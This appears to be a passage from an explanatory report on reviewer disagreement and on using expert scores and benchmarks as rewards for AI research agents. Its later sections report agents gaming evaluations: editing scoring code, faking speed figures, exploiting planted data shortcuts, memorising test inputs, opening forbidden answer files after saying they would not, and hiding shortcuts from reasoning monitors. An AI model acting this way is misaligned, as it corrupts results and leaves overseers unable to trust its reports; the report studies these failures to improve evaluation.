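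The **intraclass correlation**, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. If the papers' average scores have a variance of 1, and individual reviewers' scores vary around each average with a variance of 3, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging the scores of several independent reviewers reduces the reviewer variance. With three reviewers it falls to 1 and the ICC of the average is 0.5, and with nine it falls to 1/3 and the ICC is 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as good.

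**Kendall's tau** measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that two judges order the same way minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. If one expert ranks four attempts A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, which they knew as well as anyone could, and disagreed about a third of the time, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.33.

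### Journals and grant applications

Reviewers agree poorly at journals too, not just at machine-learning conferences. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. Studies of more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so the true figures may be lower.

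Reviewers show similar levels of agreement when they judge proposed research. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected almost 135,000 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application, and would have needed 8 to 14 for the reviewers' average score to reach an ICC of 0.75.

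Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, seem to contradict this, since they found very high agreement among reviewers of European research proposals. But they measured how far reviewers' scores lay from the average for the same proposal, and that distance can be small simply because all the proposals get similar scores. In Hesselberg and colleagues' data on four funders, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from the average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the least of the four, yet the foundation's ICC was also the lowest. Reviewers at the Kavli Trust differed from the average by a full point, but the ICC was higher because the trust's applications varied more.

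The same effect has reduced agreement between reviewers at ICLR. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 one. Fewer papers were getting clearly high scores, and more were scoring near the acceptance line, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Reviewers had not become more erratic, at least up to 2025, the last year for which the rating scale allows a direct comparison. The falling correlation does not conflict with Huang's flat trend, which comes from scores recorded after reviewers had discussed the papers.

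GRPO compares several attempts by one agent at the same task, and these attempts usually resemble each other more than papers by different authors do. Experts who agree well about a varied set of papers may therefore agree poorly about which of eight similar attempts is best.

### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence tried to isolate personal opinion by modeling each 2014 score as the sum of what all reviewers see in the paper, how generous the reviewer is in general, and what that reviewer in particular thinks of the paper. The variances of these three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared half "objective", but it would also include any mistake or prejudice that reviewers have in common.

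The personal half includes oversights and errors, which better reviewing could reduce. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate points. Only about a third of the reviewers' points also came up in the other committee. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long succession of similar reviewers would raise. In a check of 101 papers, they also found that 18% of the reviewers' claims that could be settled from the paper's text contradicted it. One reviewer, for example, complained that a paper didn't mention a study that it did discuss. The check used the final versions of the papers, so authors may have fixed some of these faults after the review.

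Liu and colleagues then drew up a checklist of common criticisms that a language model can verify. In a trial with 20 people, the checklist more than halved the error in their ranking of papers, measured against the order from NeurIPS 2021. The trial was small, but it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from what reviewers happen to notice.

The evidence that reviewers with more expertise agree more is weak. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found that specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may see more to argue about, or may receive the most difficult applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports no effect of expertise on whether reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. At ICLR, reviewers who said they were confident agreed more with each other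 than unconfident reviewers did, though the difference had shrunk by 2025.

Correcting for harsh and generous reviewers is easy but does little. In the Norwegian data it would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%.

Reviewers also weigh the same criteria differently, as Kuhn's scientists did. The NeurIPS form had reviewers comment on technical quality, clarity, originality and significance but give one overall score, so each reviewer had to decide how much each criterion counted. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring the criteria separately and letting the conference agree on how to combine the scores. Totals would then differ less, but only because the conference had chosen one set of weights for everyone.

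Reviewers can still disagree when they answer separate questions. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, the reviewers of 107 manuscripts all answered the same specific questions. They reached at least partial agreement 72% of the time on whether the manuscript was well organised, but only 52% on whether its statistics were appropriate and well described. Soundness is supposed to be the less subjective part of a review, so differing tastes cannot fully explain the disagreement.

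Some disagreement reflects uncertainty about what a piece of work will lead to, which more careful reviewing cannot remove. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which by itself makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations measure influence more than quality. Even so, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

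The chairs in 2021 asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement between the committees. In 45%, the respondent sided with their own committee, and in only 7% with the other one. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, more respondents should have changed their minds after reading the other reviews, although people also tend to defend decisions they have already made.

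Discussion raises agreement between reviewers of the same paper, but not clearly between separate committees. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it, though members of each committee may have moved closer to each other.

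Adding reviewers takes a lot of work. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that restoring ICLR's 2027 reviews to the previous year's number per paper would take about fifty more working years. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belonged among the best 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### Training on experts who disagree

Unlike a conference, a developer can average over thousands of attempts during training. If an expert's scores are randomly too high on some attempts and too low on others, the errors tend to cancel out, so the agent learns more slowly but in roughly the right direction. Averaging several experts' scores on each attempt speeds up the learning.

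Averages also hide reasoned disagreement. Suppose four experts all give one project 6 out of 10 and give another 9, 9, 3 and 3. Both average 6, so GRPO treats them as equal. If the experts split on the second project because two value originality and two value caution, adding more experts would only give a more precise estimate of the size of each camp. Keeping the individual scores, or at least their spread, would let the developer see that there was a choice to make.

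High agreement between judges does not guarantee a good reward. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly and still be wrong, and an agent trained on their decisions would learn to add unnecessary references. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models are more consistent than human ones, but consistency alone does not show that their decisions are better. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistent errors, because they give a good paper of an unfashionable kind a chance of being accepted.

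Disagreement among experts also limits what a test of an LLM judge can show. Even a judge that measured exactly the quality reviewers collectively see in each paper would not match any single reviewer, because part of each reviewer's score is personal. The best correlation it could expect with a single reviewer's scores is the square root of the ICC. Arbuzov and colleagues put this limit at 0.44 for ICLR 2027, where two human reviews correlate at 0.19. A judge that reached 0.3 would therefore agree with reviewers better than they agree with each other, but still miss much of the quality they collectively see.

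*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares its models with the agreement between human reviewers on 26,731 conference submissions. Matching that agreement is a useful minimum, but exceeding it does not make a model a better judge than the experts. The highest correlation a model can reach is greater when it is compared with the average of many experts. With an ICC of 0.25, the maximum is 0.5 against one expert and about 0.87 against the average of nine.

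The same limit applies to rankings, which Falck and colleagues collected from experts to test their judge. If 60% of qualified experts prefer one attempt and 40% prefer the other, a judge that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. A developer who reports 80% agreement on such pairs either got lucky or tested the judge on experts who agree with each other more than qualified experts in general do.

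## Building a score from a benchmark and protecting it from cheating

Experts who build a benchmark do most of their judging in advance. They decide what counts as success and write a program to measure it, which can then score thousands of attempts without further input from them. They may disagree about quality as much as reviewers do, but they have to agree on a measure, even a poor one, when they design the test.

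### The steps and their costs

*InferenceBench* (2026) illustrates the procedure. Each agent gets a language model, one Nvidia H100 (a high-end graphics processor) and two hours to build a server that runs the model as fast as possible.

The designers started with a problem where they could measure success by speed. Speed can mean several things, so they measure the wait before the first token of an answer to a long prompt, the time per token in a long answer, the number of requests per second under heavy traffic, and a mixture of all three.

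The score is the speedup over a baseline, a plain server built with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.08. That number depends heavily on the choice of baseline. vLLM, a free program for serving language models, scores 4.05 with its default settings, so the agent scored about twice as high as an unmodified installation of vLLM. A conventional search through vLLM's settings, with no language model choosing them, scored 11.53 in the same two hours.

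The total also depends on how the program combines the four speedups:

| Server | First token | Time per token | Heavy traffic | Mixture | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 | 8.08 | 13.11 |
| vLLM defaults | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 | 4.05 | 13.54 |

The benchmark uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four speedups, and the agent wins easily. With an ordinary mean, vLLM's defaults would win because their speedup under heavy traffic would outweigh everything else. A clock measures each speedup, but people choose the formula that combines them, just as they choose the weights in a rubric.

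Scores are comparable only if all agents work under the same conditions. Each agent gets identical requests and the same two hours, and only the server running at the end counts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89 under this last rule, but it would have scored 7.77 if the best valid server from each run had counted.

Scoring only speed would reward an agent for damaging the model, since a worse model can run faster. The designers therefore require each server to keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. They also check for forbidden tricks, such as swapping in a smaller model. The evidence of these tricks is scattered through long logs, so even this benchmark uses an LLM judge as well as a fixed program. A run that fails either check scores 1, the same as a run with no improvement.

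The agent can run the scoring script any number of times to check its progress. The final score uses different requests and questions, so fitting the practice set closely does not help.

The main comparison took 180 two-hour runs, or 360 hours on an H100, not counting the baselines and follow-up experiments. Training would take far more computing time because GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task. With groups of eight, a two-hour task would use 16 GPU-hours every time it came up.

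The cost of expert labour is harder to estimate, but the size of the finished benchmark gives some idea of it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) supplies 30 programming tasks, each with a reference solution showing that an honest program can pass all the tests. These solutions average 19,500 lines of code, and the longest, for an operating system kernel, has about 110,000. The average task has 59 tests that the agent can see and 93 that it cannot. Designers can avoid much of this work by inventing their data, because they then know the right answer in advance. However, an agent's behaviour on invented data may not carry over to real research.

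### Where a program can check everything that matters

Some problems need no judge because a program can score everything anyone wants from an answer. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's search system for mathematical problems, had its best-known success on one of these. The problem uses the 3⁸ = 6,561 points that have eight coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The task is to pick as many points as possible with no line among them.

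FunSearch repeats four steps:

1. It shows a language model a few high-scoring programs and asks for a better one.
2. It runs the new program, which gives every point a priority. A fixed program then goes through the points in that order and adds each one that does not complete a line.
3. It counts the points in the finished set, and this count is the score.
4. It stores the new program and favours the highest scorers when it picks examples for the next prompt.

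Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported in 2023 that FunSearch had found a set of 512 points, when the largest known set had 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large. Checking the answer is quick. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so a program only has to check 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. Cheating is difficult because the language model writes only the part that sets priorities, and the fixed program enforces the rule.

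AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same loop to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 needs. Anyone can confirm that result with algebra. *InferenceBench* notes that AlphaEvolve has also optimised computing infrastructure. The score there is again a measurement, so someone has to decide what to measure and under what conditions.

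Lean, a program that checks proofs, comes closest to a complete score for correctness. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof checked in Lean, so people could know the argument was valid without a panel of reviewers.

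Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean would also accept a proof of an accidentally easier statement. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so a reward based on it would give a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 the same score as the original refutation or the simpler ones that researchers posted within days.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, again with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P ≠ NP. Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". He relied on his knowledge of the field to make that judgment, since the Lean files contain no information about how important a theorem is. A developer who trains an agent on proofs therefore has to supply the theorems, because an agent that picked its own would get the most reward by proving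 easy ones.

### Agents that can reach the scorer

In ordinary machine-learning work, the scoring code often sits in the same folder as the code that the agent edits. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three such tasks and asked them to improve the reported result, without suggesting that they tamper with it. The agent changed the scoring code in about half of the episodes. These changes had no effect when the researchers computed the score with an untouched copy of the scoring code outside the folder.

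The figure of one half needs caution because the agents ran on small open models, and any edit to the scoring file counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The figure would also be one half if one of the two agent designs always edited the file and the other never did.

A benchmark needs separate defences to stop an agent from tampering with the scorer and from training on the test data. Atinafu and Cohen ran a script that attempted both attacks. When they used only one defence, the other attack succeeded every time, but using both defences stopped both attacks. With ordinary agents, protecting the scorer made the median episode 25% to 31% longer.

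An agent can also cheat without changing the scoring code, by falsifying what that code measures. In *InferenceBench*, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens per second and 6.4 billionths of a second per token, although the model was no faster. An H100 needs a few milliseconds just to read a model of this size from its memory once.

The accuracy check missed it because the server answered 122 of the 500 questions correctly, just above the pass mark of 121.6, which was based on the original model's score of 128. The LLM judge caught it, along with ten other runs out of 180. An upper limit on plausible speeds would have caught this case more easily, but it would miss an agent that exaggerated its speed by only 20%.

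### Shortcuts in the data

Locking the scorer doesn't help when the shortcut is in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in three prediction tasks with invented data. The agent tries to raise its score on a public test set and never sees a held-out set, where the shortcut fails.

In one task the rows come in groups, as several readings might come from one device:

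value to predict = learnable signal + the device's own constant + noise

No feature reveals a device's constant, but the same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can score very well by averaging a device's known values. The held-out set contains only new devices, so the agent has no known values to average. Another task has a less visible version of the same weakness, because each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. The overlapping data in the AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper was a similar but accidental fault.

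In the remaining task the labels are coin flips, so no method can beat 50% on new data. An agent can still score well on the public test cases by making many attempts. The smallest version has only 20 of these cases, and a random set of guesses gets at least 15 right about 2% of the time. The best of 100 random sets therefore has about an 88% chance of scoring at least 75%. A large test set is a good defence against this kind of luck, since with 20,000 cases the best of 100 would typically stay below 51%.

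Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on all three tasks, half the time with a warning against relying on overlaps, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two LLM judges decided which final solutions were reward hacking:

| Agent | Hacking without the warning (%) | Hacking with the warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
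| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi K2.5's rate looks better than it should because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

The agents were told to get a high public score, and averaging a device's past readings is a good method if the same devices will turn up later. But the agents mostly kept using it after a warning that ruled it out. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges counted as hacking also showed that the agent had noticed the problem.

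This behaviour made the public score useless. On the coin-flip task, accuracy in the hacked runs was typically 25 percentage points lower on the held-out data than in the public score, compared with half a point in the other runs. The judges saw the held-out results before deciding which runs were hacked, so this gap confirms that their labels make sense but is not independent evidence for them.

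The hacking rate fell from 70.7% on the smallest datasets to 47.9% on the largest, perhaps because more data makes the legitimate signal easier to find. It did not fall on the task with devices, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score.

### Programs that pass the tests and do not work

Zhao and colleagues use hidden tests to measure how far a visible score exaggerates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

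For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately. A hidden test combines all three in one query. The written specification requires support for such queries, and the reference solution passes both the visible and hidden tests, so a sound program should have no gap between its scores on the two sets.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests could be used to distinguish working programs from broken ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden test scores under each of the three search strategies tried. The gap grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length predicted it only loosely. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test inputs.

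Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is broader than the term's usual meaning. An agent that tries honestly but fails to make the parts work together will also have a gap. They found larger gaps in weaker models, and lack of skill explains that at least as well as cheating does. The score is too high in both cases, but the right remedy depends on the cause, because a more capable model should be better at joining the parts together but won't necessarily be more honest.

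More searching did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse with more steps. *InferenceBench* found something similar with longer time limits. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 2.42 with one hour to 3.37 with two, then fell to 3.24 with eight, partly because more of its final servers were broken or flagged for cheating.

### Looking up the answer

Agents also cheat by using an answer that someone else has left within reach. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, built tasks in ten categories, from proving an open conjecture to playing chess. In a typical task, the context makes it clear that the agent should do its own work, while a clue in the files points to somebody else's answer. Coming across the clue does not count as cheating, but opening the answer does. These are the rates for the three categories closest to scientific work, with the average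 for all ten:

| Agent | Mathematical research (%) | Protein design (%) | Software engineering (%) | All ten categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 20 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 10 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 70 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 95 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 95 | 68 | 75 |
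| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 100 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

A model's overall cheating rate can differ greatly from its rate in a single category. Claude Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest overall rate but still cheated in 62% of the mathematical research episodes. The rate also depends on the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% across nine of the categories when it ran in a general-purpose harness (the code that connects a model to its tools) instead of the one its maker provides.

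An agent's stated intentions do not reliably predict what it will do. In one protein design task, the benchmark rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The agent then wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and opened the file in its next step. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less than the others.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on matched tasks. They found fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they found. Greater ability therefore seems to increase this kind of cheating, even though it narrowed the gaps that Zhao and colleagues measured.

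These rates come from situations the researchers built to be tempting, so they do not show how often agents cheat in everyday use. Phan and colleagues add that a low rate means only that an agent passed up these particular opportunities. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports a ranking of 20 models on everyday tasks by the security company Gray Swan, with cheating rates from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a cheating rate of 47% on Phan and colleagues' tasks. Because both the model and the tasks differ, comparing the two Astra figures cannot show whether the newer model is less prone to cheating or the everyday tasks were less tempting.

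### Agents that came to cheat less

Selecting agents by a number does not always make them cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another's code for eight days. The rewrites changed how the agent searched and what it kept in memory, but not the underlying language model. The system kept seven of the 99 proposed rewrites, each because it raised the agent's average grade on a set of research tasks. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

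The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on writing kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Kernels had played no part in the selection. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran in isolation, but the researchers also put the kernels into real training runs to measure how much of the speedup remained. They counted reward hacking in 55% of cases for the original agent, 39% for a version from the middle of the process and 32% for the final one. The rate was also 39% for a similar agent that human engineers had developed over two years.

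Each agent had only 38 cases, so the fall is from about 21 cases to 12, and it comes from a single chain of rewrites. The researchers do not know which rewrite caused it. They work for Weco AI, which also developed the human-engineered agent and *SpecBench*.

The way the system graded agents may be part of the explanation. Agents saw a public score while they worked on a task, but the system chose between them using private data they never saw, so an agent that only inflated its public score would tend to lose. In the final version, every request for code also included a reminder that private data would decide the result. Reminders alone had little effect in *BAITBENCH*, so selection on private data is the more likely cause, but nobody has tested the two separately.

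Using a private grade to choose among a hundred agents turns that grade into a target too, because some of the winners will have scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the final agent on four more benchmarks that had not been used to select it. It matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all four.

One of the changes shows a drawback of locking the scoring code. The private scoring script for one task marked every test case as failed if any one of them crashed, and the final agent added a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues call the patch a repair, which seems right. Atinafu and Cohen's detector would have recorded it as an edit to the scorer, and locking the scorer would have left the bug in place.

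### Warnings, audits and penalties

Telling an agent not to cheat is easy, but its effect is inconsistent. In *BAITBENCH*, the warning lowered GPT-5.4's cheating rate by 24.4 percentage points, made no significant difference to four other agents, and came with an 8.3-point rise for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and the hacking rate was 56.3% with this instruction and 55.6% without it. Phan and colleagues found that a line such as "Don't cheat!" can reduce cheating substantially but does not reliably prevent it.

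Audits can catch tricks that nobody thought of when they wrote the scoring program. When people reread 50 of the *InferenceBench* runs, they found that the LLM judge had produced no false positives and had missed one violation. That is accurate enough for reporting results, but missed cheats do more harm in training, where they earn a high reward and become more common. Suppose that seven honest attempts at a task all make the model three times as fast, and an undetected cheat reports any higher speedup. GRPO then gives the cheat an advantage of 2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38, so training discourages all seven honest attempts.

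A developer can also penalise cheating directly, as *InferenceBench* does when it gives a flagged run a score of 1. The developer then needs a way to check for cheating, and the agent may learn to pass the check without behaving as intended. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

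When training also acts on a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the size of this effect from an existing small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

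If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, but it does not show that the pressure also caused the extra shortcuts, which the ordinary reward could have encouraged by itself.

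A developer who wants auditors to learn anything from a model's reasoning therefore has a strong reason not to reward or penalize that reasoning, even if it means tolerating a model that openly describes its shortcuts.

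## What agents gain and lose when they are optimised for a benchmark

Even an agent that never cheats learns only what its score rewards. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same two benchmarks to guide a search and then to train a model. The search found solutions far better than the code it started from. Training raised the average result but not the best one.

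### The same benchmarks for search and training

In their system, a language model describes a research idea, another step turns the description into code, and a cluster of graphics processors runs the experiment and returns a score. For one benchmark, the model had to find a better method than ordinary GRPO for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems in a fixed time. The score was the trained model's accuracy on a validation set.

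The other benchmark used nanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Each experiment ran for 25 minutes, and its score was 1 divided by the final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Si and colleagues timed only the best solution. They also had to close a loophole, because several early ideas had given the model access to the words it had to predict.

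The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, the system requested both variants of ideas that had worked and ideas unlike the earlier ones. It started with an even split and gradually increased the share of variants.

| Benchmark | Starting code | Best from search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train nanoGPT | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

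The human results differ in how hard they are to beat. The mathematics result is the best from students on a Stanford course who were assigned the same problem, while the nanoGPT result comes from a public leaderboard.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the mathematics benchmark early in its search. It found that GRPO worked better there without two of its standard parts, then tuned the settings precisely. Claude Opus 4.5 won on nanoGPT by combining changes to the network's design with tuned settings and an average of the model's recent weights. Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

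For the training experiment, Si and colleagues used GRPO to train another model, Qwen3-30B, on groups of 256 ideas for mathematics and 128 for nanoGPT. Ideas whose code failed to run got a reward of 0. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT, but the best reward in each round went up and down with no clear trend.

Much of the rise in the average may come from fewer failures. A nanoGPT idea that matches the starting code has a loss of 3.255 and scores 1 / 3.255 = 0.307. The best idea from the search had a loss of 3.141, which would score 0.318. Getting the code to run therefore added more than 25 times as much to the score as improving from the starting code to the best idea. If every idea that ran had only matched the starting code, the averages of 0.194 and 0.246 would mean that 63% of ideas ran at the start and 80% at the end.

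The model learned to propose ideas that reliably run. Two simple changes to nanoGPT, swapping one normalisation layer for another and averaging the weights over time, made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. The model's written reasoning also became shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics benchmark. They showed the model earlier ideas and their results, rewarded longer outputs, and penalised similarity to the previous round's ideas. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but none of the three clearly improved the results. The team stopped these runs early, so the runs are weak evidence that such remedies cannot work.

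### Why training on the average favours safe ideas

Suppose an agent can propose two kinds of idea. A safe idea always scores 0.25. A bold idea has a 5% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0, so its average is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Someone who can make 128 attempts and needs only one good result should choose bold ideas every time, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%.

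GRPO pushes the agent the other way. Take a group of 64 safe ideas and 64 bold ones, three of which succeed. The group's mean reward is 0.146 and its standard deviation is 0.170, which gives these advantages:

| Idea | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 64 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39 |
| Bold, succeeds | 3 | 0.9 | 4.44 | 13 |
| Bold, fails | 61 | 0 | −0.86 | −52 |

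Each success gets by far the strongest reinforcement, but the 61 failures together outweigh the three successes, so the agent learns to propose fewer bold ideas. After enough updates, all 128 ideas are safe. The average score has risen to 0.25, but the best score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.25. Bold ideas would have to succeed about 28% of the time to match the safe ones' average.

The average score is the right target for an agent that gets one attempt at each task, such as fixing a customer's software. The best result matters more in a search for discoveries, as long as its high score is not a scoring error.

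Training can narrow an agent's ideas even when the alternatives are equally good, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose ideas A and B both earn 1 and everything else earns 0. The agent proposes A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average reward is 0.5 and both ideas beat it by 0.5. In their simplified model of training, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's grows at a rate of

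0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

Training reinforces A more than B only because A comes up more often, and this makes A come up even more often. This happens only when some of the other ideas are worse than both A and B.

Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If six of eight attempts produce A, two produce B, and each originally earns a reward of 1, the correction raises the reward to 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The correction is harder to apply to research because someone has to decide when two research ideas count as the same, whereas a program can tell whether two attempts ended on the same square.

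Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, replace the average reward with an objective that favours the best results:

log of the average of e^(β × reward)

A larger β gives more weight to high rewards. When β is 1, the scores before taking the logarithm are 1.28 for the safe idea in the example above and 1.07 for the bold one. When β is 10, they are 12 and 406. The bold idea overtakes the safe one when β is about 4. No fixed β worked well for every problem, so the method adjusts it during training.

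The method also starts many attempts from promising earlier solutions. For each problem, it trains an open model for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, at a cost of about $500. Its program for one GPU task took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method also improved on the best known results for an old Paul Erdős problem and for removing noise from single-cell data.

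These results show that training can improve the average outcome without losing the best one. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model on one problem and need only its best solution. They don't ask whether the training makes the model better at research on other problems.

### Edits that look varied but are not

An agent's ideas can also become less varied even when nobody trains the model. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which an unmodified language model edits a training program, runs it and keeps the edit if the score improves. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. A developer who only checked that the agent was editing different lines of code would have missed this.

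He and colleagues also measured the improved programs on separate tests that the agent did not see. In the mathematics task, for example, the agent saw scores on school-level word problems, while the separate tests used harder mathematics problems and science questions. They compared the ordinary loop with random choices from the edits that the model had proposed in its first round, and with a remedy of their own called DAPS. Multiplying the average gain on each task by the share that carried over gives these approximate figures:

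| Task | Ordinary loop, seen score | Ordinary loop, separate tests | Random edits, separate tests | DAPS, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (fall in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Writing prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

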